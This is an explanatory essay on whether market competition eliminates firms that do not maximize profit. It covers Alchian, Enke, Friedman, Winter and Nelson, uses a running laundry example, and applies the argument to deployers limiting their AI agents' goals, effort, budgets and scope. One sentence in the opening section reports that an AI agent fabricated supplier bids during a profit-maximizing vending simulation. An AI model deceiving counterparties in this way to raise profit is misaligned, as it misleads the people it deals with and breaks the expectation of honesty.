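# Market selection arguments and AI agents: does competition eliminate firms that do not maximize?

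## Firms, selection and bounded AI agents: the basic terms

Market selection is the process by which firms that earn more grow and firms that lose money shrink or close, which changes the mix of behaviour in the market. The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition leaves only firms that act as if they maximized profit, whatever their managers intend. A version for financial markets claims that competition leaves only investors with correct beliefs. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman made the best-known early arguments about selection among firms in the 1950s, and *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys the theorems and counterexamples that followed. The same question now comes up about AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and carry out work over many steps. Some companies deliberately limit what their agents try to do,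 and this might put those companies at a competitive disadvantage.

Suppose two companies collect and wash laundry in the same city, and both use AI agents to take orders, plan routes, buy detergent and answer complaints. The order-filling company's owner tells its agent to fill the day's orders at the posted price and then stop. The profit-raising company's owner tells its agent to raise profit without limit. By four in the afternoon, the order-filling agent has finished, while the other is testing a weekend surcharge, haggling with the detergent supplier and writing to hotels. Would competition eliminate the order-filling company?

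Businesses of roughly this kind exist. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, with the instruction "Your task is to generate profits". Andon Labs has since opened full shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) reported that a lead agent acts as their chief executive and sub-agents handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. For its San Francisco store, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

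These instructions look similar but set different targets. Any profit above zero satisfies "turn a profit", and "generate profits" doesn't specify how much is enough. The simulated business in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* comes closer to the profit-raising company. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it holds at the end, so more is always better. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record in a competitive run of Andon Labs' vending simulation, with a mean final balance of $11,182. It fabricated supplier bids during the run, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported.

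### Maximizers and satisficers

A maximizer always takes the available option that scores highest on its objective. Given five quotes for detergent that differ only in price, it buys the cheapest. A satisficer takes the first option it finds that meets a set threshold, then stops searching. If it accepts any price up to $2 a litre and the first quote is $1.90, it buys without reading the other four. If V(a) is the value of option a, the maximizer picks the a with the largest V(a), while the satisficer picks the first a it finds for which V(a) is at least some number k.

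The notion comes from Herbert Simon, who doubted that people facing complicated choices could do the calculations that economic theory ascribed to them. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he gave the example of someone selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. The seller has to answer each offer before seeing the next, and so accepts the first one that meets the threshold. The seller raises the threshold when good offers come easily, and otherwise lowers it or looks for other buyers. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon remarked that an organization needs positive profits to survive, but not maximum profits.

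A threshold alone does not make someone a satisficer, however. Simon showed in an appendix to the 1955 paper that a seller who knows the odds of each offer can calculate the best threshold for each day, which equals the price the seller can expect by waiting and continuing to choose well. Suppose one offer arrives each day, anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000 with equal likelihood, and the house must be sold by the third day. On day three the seller takes whatever comes, on average $15,000, so on day two the seller should refuse anything lower. A seller who waits on day one has an even chance of getting an acceptable offer on day two, averaging $17,500, and an even chance of having to take the day-three offer, averaging $15,000. The best threshold for day one is therefore $16,250.

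This seller is a maximizer, but an onlooker would see only someone accepting the first good-enough offer. Simon's satisficer does not know the odds and arrives at a threshold by trial and adjustment. Simon allowed that in the long run such adjustment might even amount to optimal choice, once search costs are counted. The resemblance matters for market selection because a firm's profits depend on what it does and not on the reasoning behind it.

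### Rules, earnings and growth

Selection needs something durable to act on, such as a decision rule, which is a lasting way of turning circumstances into actions. For example, a firm might reorder detergent when stock falls to ten drums, or charge cost plus 30 per cent. Simon and three colleagues worked out a more elaborate rule for factories that face fluctuating demand and must choose between changing output and holding stock. By assuming that all costs were quadratic, they reduced a nearly intractable problem to a linear formula that needs only the expected value of future sales. The rule was optimal for the simplified factory but, as Simon put it, at best satisfactory for a real one.

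Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter call such rules routines. Their book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) describes firms by their capabilities, their decision rules and their search for better ones, rather than assuming that every firm solves a maximization problem. An AI agent's standing instructions are a decision rule in this sense, but an unusual one, because the company can read them word for word and rewrite them in a minute.

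Profit leads to growth largely through retained earnings, the profit that a firm keeps instead of paying out to its owners. If the order-filling company earns $100,000, pays its owner $60,000 and buys a second van with the rest, its retained earnings are $40,000. Blume and Easley describe two ways in which poor results could force a firm out of the market. A firm that relies on retained earnings will eventually use them up if it keeps losing money, and one that depends on outside finance may be unable to get it.

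Fitness is the expected growth of a behaviour's share of the market. It tends to rise with profit, but not always. If two laundries each earn $100,000 a year, and one pays it all out to its owners while the other spends it on vans, their fitness differs. Risk can also make fitness differ from expected profit, because fitness depends on compound growth. Suppose a pricing policy has even odds each year of raising a company's capital by 60 per cent or halving it. The expected gain is 5 per cent a year, but one good year followed by one bad year turns $100 into $160 and then into $80. A steady policy that adds 3 per cent every year has a lower expected profit, but over many years it will almost certainly leave the company larger.

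How much a small difference in performance matters depends on how returns rise with relative performance. Suppose one laundry is 10 per cent faster than its rival. If it wins 10 per cent more orders, returns are proportional. If it wins twice as many, returns are convex, meaning that they rise more than in proportion to relative performance. Winner-take-all is the extreme case, as when a booking app sends every customer to the quickest laundry and a slightly slower one gets none.

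### Learning, copying and selection

Suppose that agents with open-ended profit goals handle half of the city's laundry today and 70 per cent of it in five years. The market may have selected for them, but other histories fit these figures equally well.

The owner of the order-filling company might notice that the hotels went elsewhere and lift the cap. This is learning, in which a firm changes its behaviour because of its own experience. The owner might instead hear what the competitor's instructions contain and paste them in, which is copying. A third possibility is that neither owner changes anything, but the profit-raising company buys more vans each year and the order-filling one does not. Only this difference in growth is selection in the strict sense, because the composition of the market shifts while each firm's behaviour stays the same.

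Economists often do not distinguish selection from learning and copying. Blume and Easley treat learning and selection as separate reasons why a market might come to look rational even though its members do not start out that way, while Nelson and Winter (2002), in *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, treat a firm's routines as the product of both. If the owner of the order-filling company lifts the cap in time, the company survives and the bounded behaviour disappears. Under strict selection, the company and the behaviour survive or disappear together. Learning and copying can also work much faster than selection, since no firm has to go out of business first. They can also lead firms to adopt caps if an uncapped agent does something alarming enough.

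### Four ways to bound an agent

A bounded agent is an AI agent that someone has deliberately limited in its goal, effort, resources or scope of action. A company can impose any of these four limits without the others.

The order-filling agent has a capped goal, meaning that achievement beyond a certain level is worth nothing to it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) formalizes this idea. Designers give the agent a target range, called an aspiration set, and the agent must act so that the expected total of the measured quantity falls inside that range. An agent with a target of 190 to 210 washed loads would do no better by washing 300. Many courses of action usually qualify, and the agent chooses among them by further criteria, such as safety. Goals can also be capped in time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that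 a system whose goal covers only a local, time-limited task has no incentive to keep operating after the time limit.

Capping an agent's goal does not limit the means it uses, though. An agent that must fill 200 orders could hire forty spare vans to make sure it does. This is one reason to consider the remaining limits separately.

Limited effort concerns how hard the agent works at each step. Anthropic's *Effort* describes a setting for this, with levels from low to max. At lower levels, Claude thinks less about the same problem and makes fewer calls to outside tools. The setting influences how much Claude does but doesn't fix an exact amount, so Claude still gives a hard enough problem some thought at the lowest level.

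An agent has limited resources when there is a limit on the total money, time or computing it can use. With Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a customer gives Claude an allowance of tokens, the small units of text that language models process, for a whole task. Claude sees a running countdown and paces itself to finish in an orderly way. The allowance is advisory, and Claude may exceed it when stopping halfway through an action would do more harm than completing it. A separate setting strictly caps the output of each request. The size of an agent's total budget therefore doesn't determine how much it thinks about each step.

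Limited scope restricts which actions the agent may take. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Every such agreement includes a shutdown timer, after which the agent must stop until somebody confirms a new agreement. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the agent proposes a ceiling of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the bookings, so the agreement limits resources too. If a wider scope would produce much better results, the agent must say so and seek approval. Under these terms, a laundry agent could report that the hotels look promising but could not write to them without being asked.

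The profit-raising company might well impose three of these four limits. Its agent's goal has no ceiling, but the agent may still run at medium effort, on a fixed monthly budget, and without authority to sign a lease.

### Developer, deployer and agent

The developer builds an AI model, and the deployer puts agents built on it to work in a business. In the office shop Anthropic was the developer and also, with Andon Labs, the deployer; the agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7 together with its instructions and tools. The laundry companies are deployers only. (OpenAI's own usage differs: it calls a business that builds on its models a "developer".)

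A deployer can limit an AI agent through the goal and effort level it sets, and a developer may train in restrictions that apply whoever deploys the model. OpenAI, for instance, bars its models from seeking revenue for OpenAI, or accumulating money, data or computing power, as ends in themselves. A model may still pursue profit for a deployer who asks for it.

A company and its agent can also have different objectives. A profit-maximizing deployer may choose a low effort level because tokens cost money, so a maximizing firm can end up running a bounded agent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and describes it as very plausible that people could build economically transformative systems from bounded tools. The deployer has the customers, bank balance and retained earnings, so showing that an agent does not maximize is not enough to show that its company will earn less.

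### What "eliminated" can mean

If the order-filling company did lose out to its competitors, several things could happen to it. In the simplest case, it loses money until its funds run out, then it closes and its vans are sold at auction.

The order-filling company could also survive with a vanishing share of capital. Suppose both companies start with $1 million and reinvest all they earn, the order-filling company at a return of 8 per cent a year and the profit-raising company at 10. The order-filling company never makes a loss, and after 50 years it is about 47 times its original size. But its share of the two companies' combined capital falls from 50 per cent to 45 after ten years, 29 after fifty and 14 after a hundred, and continues towards zero. Theorists commonly count this as elimination. Blume and Easley use "vanish" both for firms that exhaust their retained earnings and for investors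 whose share of total wealth tends to zero, so a theorem that some group vanishes need not mean that anyone goes bankrupt.

The order-filling company could also survive with a stable share. If the owner of the profit-raising company instead takes the additional two percentage points out each year as dividends, both companies grow at 8 per cent and each keeps half of the market for as long as this continues, even though the profit-raising company is more profitable every year.

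## The original argument of Alchian, Enke and Friedman

The selection argument grew out of a dispute about how managers set prices and hire workers. Economics textbooks taught marginal analysis, in which a firm expands until the revenue from one more unit no longer exceeds the cost of producing it. A laundry, for example, would take on more loads as long as the next load brought in more than it cost to wash. To follow this rule, the owner would have to know how costs change with volume and how many customers a lower price would attract.

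In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen did not set prices this way but used a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, describes the long exchange of articles that followed. In 1946 Richard Lester attacked marginal analysis, partly with managers' answers to questionnaires, and Fritz Machlup defended it. Armen Alchian, who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, discussed both articles in class. As he later summed up the dispute, both men judged the theory by whether businessmen think in marginal terms, which Lester denied and Machlup affirmed. Alchian considered both positions irrelevant. His colleague Stephen Enke heard about these comments and urged him to write them up, although Alchian thought them too obvious to publish.

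### Why "maximize profit" is no guide to action

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian went further than the surveys had. He argued that managers do not maximize profit, because under uncertainty the instruction to do so does not specify which action to take.

Suppose a laundry's owner is deciding whether to open a second site. Opening it has even odds of a $200,000 profit or a $60,000 loss, an average profit of $70,000. Keeping one site has even odds of a $70,000 or $50,000 profit, an average of $60,000. At the end of the year, the owner may be able to tell which plan would have earned more. Beforehand, each plan offers a range of outcomes, and because the ranges overlap, neither plan is the one that maximizes profit. The owner can only prefer one range to the other. Picking the higher average is one way to choose, but Alchian objected that it ignores how widely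 the outcomes vary, which is what makes the choice difficult. An AI agent instructed to raise profit without limit faces the same problem. Until someone settles how much risk is acceptable, the agent cannot tell from the instruction whether to open the second site.

Alchian had met this problem at the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded largely by the US Air Force, where he tested the formulas that contractors used to predict how much labour an aircraft would need. For a run of 1,000 aircraft, the predictions were off by 25 per cent on average. If two plans differ by less than the error in the forecasts, nobody has an objective basis for choosing between them. Levallois argues that this work convinced Alchian that better methods of maximization would not solve the problem.

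### Survival without foresight

Alchian therefore looked at firms' results instead of their intentions. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote. Profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever reasoning led to their results. A firm also needs to be better only than its actual competitors. Alchian pointed out that the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Similarly, if every laundry in a city wastes a third of its detergent, one that wastes a quarter will prosper.

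To show how much selection could do without foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by car, each choosing a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours, because everyone else will have run out of fuel. An onlooker might call the remaining travellers wise, though they were just lucky. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, some of the stranded travellers can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed route.

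Alchian used the same reasoning to answer the evidence from surveys. If wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce, the industry may still come to use less labour. For example, a hand laundry might need three hours of work and $10 of machinery for each batch, and a mechanized one might need one hour and $50 of machinery. At a wage of $20 an hour, both spend $70 a batch. At $25, the hand laundry spends $85 and the mechanized one $75. The mechanized laundry now has the better chance of surviving and growing, and as it grows, the average amount of labour per machine falls, as marginal analysis would have predicted. The interviewer could not learn this from the owners' answers, even though they were accurate, because the change was in the mix of firms and not within any one firm.

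Alchian first described selection in the strict sense, then added deliberate behaviour. Owners who cannot calculate the best action imitate what seems to have worked for others, such as a customary markup, a competitor's price or a standard advertising budget. They often copy imperfectly, and some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements, which others then copy. He concluded that imitation, innovation and positive profits are the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

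Alchian was less hopeful about trial and error. It can lead a firm to the best possible position only if the firm can tell whether each trial succeeded and every step is an improvement. Alchian compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to go down. A changing market makes even the first condition hard to meet. If a laundry raises its prices in the month that a competitor closes, its higher profit is weak evidence that the new prices were a good idea.

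The economist Edith Penrose objected that Alchian had taken competition for granted. She asked what creates the competition that selects firms, if not people trying to make profits. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Alchian replied that she had confused the profits firms intend with the profits they realize. He also said his theory did not depend on the comparison with biology, which he had added because readers of a draft thought it would help.

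Alchian's reply works for the survival test, since a firm can survive on an accidental profit as well as on a planned one. It deals less well with the pressure on other firms. A profitable laundry takes customers from its competitors only if its owner chooses to expand or cut prices, and an owner who is content with its present size may do neither.

### Enke: from positive profit to maximum profit

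Under Alchian's test, inefficient firms can survive as long as their competitors are inefficient too. Enke argued in 1951 that active competition would eliminate such firms in the long run. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote in their survey, he wrote that the survivors would be firms that had "almost or completely" optimized their position, whether by luck or skill. Only these firms would earn normal profit, the return just large enough to keep capital in a business.

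Suppose three laundries can wash a load for $8, $9 and $10, counting normal profit as a cost, and the going price is $11. All three pass Alchian's test of positive profit. The $8 laundry then expands and new firms copy its methods, which pushes the price down. The $10 laundry can no longer cover its costs once the price falls below $10, and the $9 laundry can't once it falls below $9. When the price reaches $8, only laundries using the cheapest method remain, and they earn just enough to continue. A firm must now maximize profit to survive, so the firms that pass Alchian's test are the same ones that would pass a test of maximum profit. Enke concluded that economists could then predict the behaviour of the whole industry as if every firm knew how to maximize its long-run profit.

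Enke's reasoning has two limits. First, he exempted isolated monopolies, so the only laundry in a mountain town might spend $10 a load indefinitely. Second, competitive pressure comes only from methods that firms already use. If an untried method would cost $6 a load, the price still stops falling at $8, and every surviving firm misses a saving of $2 a load. As Blume and Easley put it, selection can work only on behaviour that is present in the economy.

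### Friedman's "as if"

Milton Friedman used the selection argument as part of a broader argument about how to test theories. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that a theory should be tested by comparing its predictions with experience, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. In his example, a ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as if it were in a vacuum, so the formula for a vacuum works for the ball even though it is falling through air. The same formula does not work for a feather.

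Friedman gave two further examples. The leaves on a tree are arranged roughly as if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as possible and knew the relevant physics. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he could work out the angles with complicated formulas. People do not think he actually does this, but he would not be an expert if he could not somehow get much the same results.

Friedman then argued that firms likewise behave, under a wide range of circumstances, as if they were rationally seeking to maximize their expected returns and knew everything about costs and demand that this requires. In his view, a businessman who says that he sets prices by average cost is about as informative as a billiard player who says that he "just figures it out". Friedman thought that testing economic theories by asking businessmen about their decisions was like testing theories of longevity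 by asking people in their eighties why they had lived so long.

Part of his evidence for the claim was natural selection. The immediate cause of a firm's behaviour could be habit, chance or anything else. If the firm happened to behave as a well-informed maximizer would, it would prosper and gain the resources to expand. Otherwise it would usually shrink, and only "the addition of resources from outside" could keep it going. Friedman mentioned this exception in passing, but it could cover many firms, because a wealthy owner, a patient investor, a bank or a government can steadily supply resources to a firm that is making losses.

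Friedman also moves quickly from failing to maximize to losing resources. A laundry that earns less than it could is not maximizing, but it may still gain resources every year. To conclude that competition eliminates such a firm, he needs either something like Enke's falling price, which would turn the missed profit into a loss, or a definition of elimination that includes firms that grow but lose market share.

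Friedman had a second reason for believing that firms act like maximizers, and he considered it even more important than selection. Economists had applied the hypothesis to countless specific problems, and its implications had repeatedly gone uncontradicted. He admitted that this record was extremely hard to document, but it means that a flaw in the selection argument removes only one reason for believing the hypothesis and does not settle whether it predicts well.

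### How much less Alchian claimed

*Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary thinking about business strategy, calls Alchian's version "much milder" than Friedman's because Alchian expected selection to produce firms that are better than their competitors but not necessarily optimal. Alchian rejected the stronger conclusion. He wrote that treating positive and maximum profit as the same thing under perfect competition hides an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption". He also warned that economists might be "pushing [their] luck too far" if they argued that firms' responses to change would converge on those they would have chosen with perfect foresight.

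Levallois sees less difference between Alchian and Friedman. He thinks Alchian trusted that an industry would come to consist of maximizing firms, so Friedman's use of the argument was no great departure. Alchian's article gives this some support, since he allows that survival may push firms towards an optimum that none of them can know. But firms can move towards an optimum without ever reaching it, and Alchian's explicit statements about maximum profit are all sceptical. His text fits better with the milder reading that selection may push firms towards the optimum but need not get them there.

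They also differed over what firms could maximize. In a footnote, Friedman accepted Alchian's point that nobody can deliberately maximize profit in advance. He wrote "expected returns" instead, which he meant to cover several ways of ranking uncertain prospects, and set the matter aside as not basic to his argument about method. But whether selection favours maximizers depends on what they maximize, because a risky policy can have the higher expected profit and still leave a company smaller in the long run.

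### The six premises

Friedman did not list the conditions under which selection would leave only firms that act like profit maximizers. Sidney Winter took up that task in 1964, and later critics added to it. Friedman's version needs six premises:

1. Variety: at least one competitor in the market acts as a profit maximizer would.
2. Persistence: firms keep their decision rules long enough for profits to reward them, or other firms copy the successful rules.
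3. Fitness match: the rule that earns the most profit is also the rule whose share of the market grows fastest.
4. Stable ranking: the most profitable rule stays the most profitable as prices and the mix of firms change.
5. No outside rescue: nobody keeps supplying money to firms that fail to maximize.
6. Enough time: the process runs for long enough, and luck affects profits little enough, for differences between rules to decide which firms survive.

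Some of these premises come from the early debate. The one about outside rescue comes from Friedman's own exception. Persistence became an issue because, as Levallois notes, critics including Penrose and Winter complained that Alchian had not said what, like genes, keeps a firm's behaviour the same from year to year. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions*, a 2007 blog post, addresses the need for enough time. It objects that economists know little about how competitive selection works and questions whether it is fast and precise enough to justify treating surviving firms as even approximately efficient.

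Alchian's version requires much weaker assumptions. It assumes only that firms differ, that their differences last for a while, and that firms that keep losing money close. An economist can then predict the direction of change, such as a decline in hand laundries when wages rise, without claiming that the remaining laundries maximize profit.

The difference between the two versions matters for the laundry whose AI agent fills the day's orders and stops. By Alchian's test, the laundry survives as long as it covers its costs. A competitor with a more ambitious agent threatens it only by pushing prices below those costs or taking too many of its customers. The conclusion that the laundry must disappear just because its agent leaves some profit unearned requires all six premises, plus the assumption that the agent's limits make the laundry itself less profitable.

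### Koopmans's objection

In 1957, Tjalling Koopmans objected to how economists used the selection argument. If they believe in profit maximization because firms that depart from it are penalized, he wrote, then "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization" (quoted in Blume and Easley 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*). An economist who took his advice would model firms that follow various rules, let them grow or close according to their profits and losses, and check whether the survivors behave like maximizers.

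The two kinds of model can give different predictions. If all laundries already maximize, a rise in wages leads each of them to choose a new balance of workers and machines. If the industry adjusts through selection, the balance shifts only as hand laundries shrink and mechanized ones expand, at a speed that depends on how much profit the owners reinvest. The growth of the mechanized laundries also changes the price of washing, which changes everyone's profits again. Blume and Easley therefore split the market selection hypothesis into two claims. The first is that market forces eliminate firms that do not maximize profits. The second is that the ordinary theory of market equilibrium, in which every firm maximizes, describes where the market ends up. Koopmans's objection concerns the second claim, which could be false even if non-maximizers do disappear.

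Friedman's essay contains a possible reply, which is that a more general theory is not always worth the trouble. Someone timing a ball dropped from a roof can reasonably ignore air resistance. But other parts of the essay favour Koopmans. Friedman found it more attractive to explain the arrangement of leaves by how sunlight makes them grow than by an imaginary search for light, because the growth explanation belonged to a more general theory that had survived more tests. He also held that a hypothesis is incomplete until it specifies where it works and how large its errors are elsewhere. Physicists can calculate how much air resistance will slow a feather. Economists need a model of the selection process to make a similar calculation for firms when one of the six premises fails.

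## Whether there is a maximizer to select and whether its rules last

Koopmans wanted economists to model the selection process instead of assuming its result. Sidney Winter did this in his Yale doctoral dissertation, which he began in 1959 and published in 1964 as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*. He built simple models of an industry in which firms follow set rules, and checked whether competition would produce the result Friedman expected. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he reported that the answer depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Winter had chosen the firms' rules mainly because they were easy to analyse, so his models show what selection could do but don't establish what it does in real industries.

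### Actions and rules of action

According to Gojon (2023), Winter's main complaint about Alchian was that Alchian did not distinguish actions from rules of action or analyse how the process unfolds over time. Washing by hand this month is an action a laundry takes, while washing by hand whenever that is cheaper is a rule, which covers other months too. A firm profits from its actions, but that profit changes the industry's later behaviour only if the firm keeps using the rule that produced them.

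Suppose a city has 100 laundries of equal size and two ways of scheduling vans. Each month, the better schedule lets a laundry expand its capacity by 10 per cent, while the worse one shrinks it by 10 per cent. If every owner picks a schedule once and keeps it, and half happen to pick the better one, that half will have 55 per cent of the city's capacity after a month and 92 per cent after a year. Now suppose that every owner tosses a coin each month instead. The lucky half again has 55 per cent after the first month, but a firm that grew by choosing the best action by luck is no more likely to choose it again. On average, only half of the city's capacity therefore runs on the better schedule in the second month, and the same is true in the twelfth.

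Even when rules last, competition may not separate good ones from bad ones. In the earlier example of rising wages, the hand and mechanized laundries have equal costs when the wage is $20 an hour. At $15, washing by hand costs $55 a batch and the mechanized method costs $65, so a laundry that always washes by hand does exactly what a maximizer would do and earns just as much. Even thirty years of competition at that wage would not separate the two rules. If the wage then rises to $25, always washing by hand costs the laundry $10 a batch more than the mechanized method would.

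Economists assume profit maximization largely to predict how firms will respond to something new, such as a tax or a jump in wages. Selection has tested the surviving rules only in conditions that have already occurred, which weakens Friedman's argument as support for those predictions.

The selection argument also requires a firm to keep its rule as it grows. If a laundry prospers because its owner inspects every shirt, and the profits pay for a second site, the hired manager there may not follow the same rule. A company can copy an AI agent's instructions exactly to a second site, but the customers and suppliers there may differ.

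Winter also argued, in Gojon's account, that selection could not work fast enough to eliminate non-maximizing behaviour completely. In the laundry example, changing wages could be one reason. Each time the wage crosses $20, the cheaper method becomes the more expensive one, and firms that grew under the old wage start to shrink. If this happens every few years, laundries following one fixed rule will not have time to drive those following the other out of the city.

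### What would count as a maximizer

The variety premise requires a maximizer in the market, but what "maximizing" means in an evolutionary setting is neither obvious nor straightforward, as Hodgson (1994) concluded in *Optimisation and Evolution*. Hodgson also returned to Winter's critique of Friedman and elaborated the circumstances in which selection might favour maximizers.

The laundries show why it is hard to say whether there is a maximizer to select. One firm might earn the most this year because its fixed method happens to suit this year's wage. Another might have a flexible rule that earns the most on average across all the wages that could occur, but it has to pay for both kinds of equipment every year. A third might earn less than either but grow faster because its owner reinvests everything. Each maximizes something. Friedman's argument requires either one firm that is best in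 all these respects or a reason why the differences do not matter.

Maximizing also requires a list of options to choose from. Winter came to regard this as the deepest problem with the standard theory, deeper than its assumptions about motives or its failure to explain how firms do the calculation. Real firms have to discover or invent their options, or pick a few from a set too large to examine. A laundry with ten things to decide, from detergent to delivery hours, and five options for each has 9,765,625 possible combinations. Trying one a day would take more than 26,000 years. The firm has to stop adding candidates at some point, even if it then compares them with great care. Winter therefore calls some form of satisficing a "forced move" for any real decision-maker. He adds that the firm need not set a stopping point beforehand, since it can leave open whether to search further until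 it chooses.

If he is right, no firm in a complicated business maximizes over everything it could do, and the variety premise, read literally, is false. A weaker version may still hold, in which some firm uses a rule good enough that its shortfall from the maximum hardly matters. That depends partly on where firms get their ideas. Winter stresses that public research, universities and other institutions shape the options a firm finds when it searches. Laundries that buy from the same equipment makers and hire from the same trade school may all lack the same good idea, so a market with hundreds of firms can have much less variety than one would expect from their number.

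### Why firms keep their routines

The persistence premise has better support. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon led a group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology that studied how businesses made decisions. They found that large firms set prices, output and inputs through standard operating procedures and local problem-solving, within policies set higher up, rather than by comparing the alternatives case by case. Winter saw that this work complemented his own, because the Carnegie group had described firms well without working out how such firms would affect a whole market, and he had modelled the market with little thought to whether his firms were realistic. The routines in his book with Richard Nelson, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, draw heavily on the Carnegie research.

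Habit is one reason routines last. Winter describes an experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan in which pairs of people played a cooperative game and became quicker with experience. Their speed depended on the form in which they met the problem, whereas a calculating player would have handled any logically equivalent version equally well. The pairs had acquired a joint skill, which people keep using because it is fast and requires little thought. Another reason is that a routine can work as a truce. If the drivers and the washing staff have finally agreed who unloads the vans, a manager who changes the procedure reopens the quarrel. Winter notes that the idea of a truce is better at explaining why routines persist than at explaining which way they will change.

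Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe how organizations search among alternative routines and become more likely to use a routine after it meets a target and less likely after it misses one. A laundry that aims for a profit of $50,000 and earns $60,000 will therefore count its routine as a success, even if another would have earned $100,000.

Winter distinguishes the nominal routine, which prescribes how to do something, from the true routine, the pattern of behaviour that recurs. The two can differ, and a market rewards or punishes the true routine. An AI agent's written instructions are only its nominal routine, because what the agent repeatedly does also depends on its model and tools.

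A firm that keeps changing what it does can still follow a lasting procedure for making those changes. Winter's example is the chipmaker Intel, which brought out a new generation of chips every 18 to 24 months for decades. Each generation was new, but the work of producing it was familiar to Intel. Selection could favour such a procedure even though its products keep changing. Constant change can also be a disadvantage. The overview *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes research by Elizabeth Pontikes and William Barnett in which organizations had to commit consistently to a field of knowledge before they could use it in the market. Organizations that moved into a field quickly once it had proved valuable gained less from it.

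### How satisficers can reach the competitive outcome

Firms that keep their routines until something goes wrong are satisficers. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, compared an orthodox analysis of a competitive industry with a selection model and proved a theorem connecting them. Under certain conditions, even satisficing firms can bring the industry to the textbook competitive outcome, because competition pushes profits down to the firms' thresholds.

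The three washing methods from the discussion of Enke, which cost $8, $9 and $10 a load with normal profit included, are enough for a small model of this kind. Each machine washes 100 loads a day. If the city has N machines, the price of a load in dollars is 20 − N, so every additional machine lowers it by $1. The laundries are too small to consider their own effect on the price, and they behave as follows:

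1. A laundry whose price is above its cost keeps its method, and in any month it may buy another machine.
2. A laundry that exactly covers its cost changes nothing.
3. A laundry whose price is below its cost searches for another method and adopts what it finds only if it is cheaper. Until it finds one, it may have to sell a machine.

If every laundry maximized, all of them would use the $8 method and the city would have 12 machines, which makes the price $8. Suppose the city instead starts with ten one-machine laundries that use the $10 method. The price is $10, so every owner earns a normal profit and is satisfied. Nobody searches for another method, so the industry stays as it is indefinitely, with the price $2 higher than it could be.

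To go further, the industry needs what the title of Winter's article calls an innovating remnant, somebody who tries new methods even when nothing is wrong. Suppose one such owner discovers the $8 method. That laundry now earns $2 a load above its cost and buys a second machine, which brings the price down to $9. The nine others now lose $1 a load, so they start to search. Some find the $9 method, cover their costs again and stop. But the $8 laundry still earns $1 a load above its cost, so it buys a third machine. The price falls to $8, and the owners who settled for the $9 method must search again or shrink. Whenever a laundry closes, the price rises and a laundry with the $8 method has a reason to expand. The process stops only when the city has 12 machines, all using the $8 method.

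Nelson and Winter's book analyses selection with Markov processes, in which the odds of the next step depend only on the present state of the industry. The same reasoning applies to the laundries. The city can have only a finite number of combinations of machines and methods. As long as the restless owner or a newcomer keeps experimenting, and every search has some chance of finding the $8 method, some sequence of events can lead from any combination to the resting point. Once the industry gets there, no laundry has a reason to change. The industry will therefore reach that point with probability one, but that could take two years or two hundred.

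The selection argument depends on several conditions. Somebody must be able to find the best method. Owners who find it must not drop it for a worse one, as they might if dissatisfied owners switched methods at random. Costs and demand must also stay constant while the industry adjusts.

The level of the thresholds also matters. If one family is content to earn $1 a load less than normal profit, it can keep using the $9 method indefinitely at a price of $8. The city still ends up with 12 machines and a price of $8, so the textbook prediction about the market is correct even though one survivor does not maximize. Of Blume and Easley's two claims about selection, the one about market equilibrium is nearly true in this case, but the one about elimination is false.

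The model also depends on a few experimenters for all its progress and does not explain who pays them. At the resting point, no laundry earns more than a normal profit. In Winter's later account of Intel, the people and equipment devoted to change are an overhead that a firm can carry only if its current products earn enough. Intense price competition could therefore leave firms unable to fund the search on which the result relies. Near the end of his 1971 article, Winter turned to Schumpeterian competition, in which firms compete through new products and methods. If somebody finds a $7 method before the industry has settled at $8, the resting point moves, and the laundries may always be adjusting to a new innovation.

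### Growth from retained earnings

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter combined routines and search with growth. In their account, the most profitable firms tend to drive the others out. One of the book's models supports Friedman's conclusion in the long run. As Blume and Easley summarize it, prices are fixed, and all firms have access to the same technology and invest out of retained earnings. The industry settles into a steady state in which the surviving firms act as if they maximized profit.

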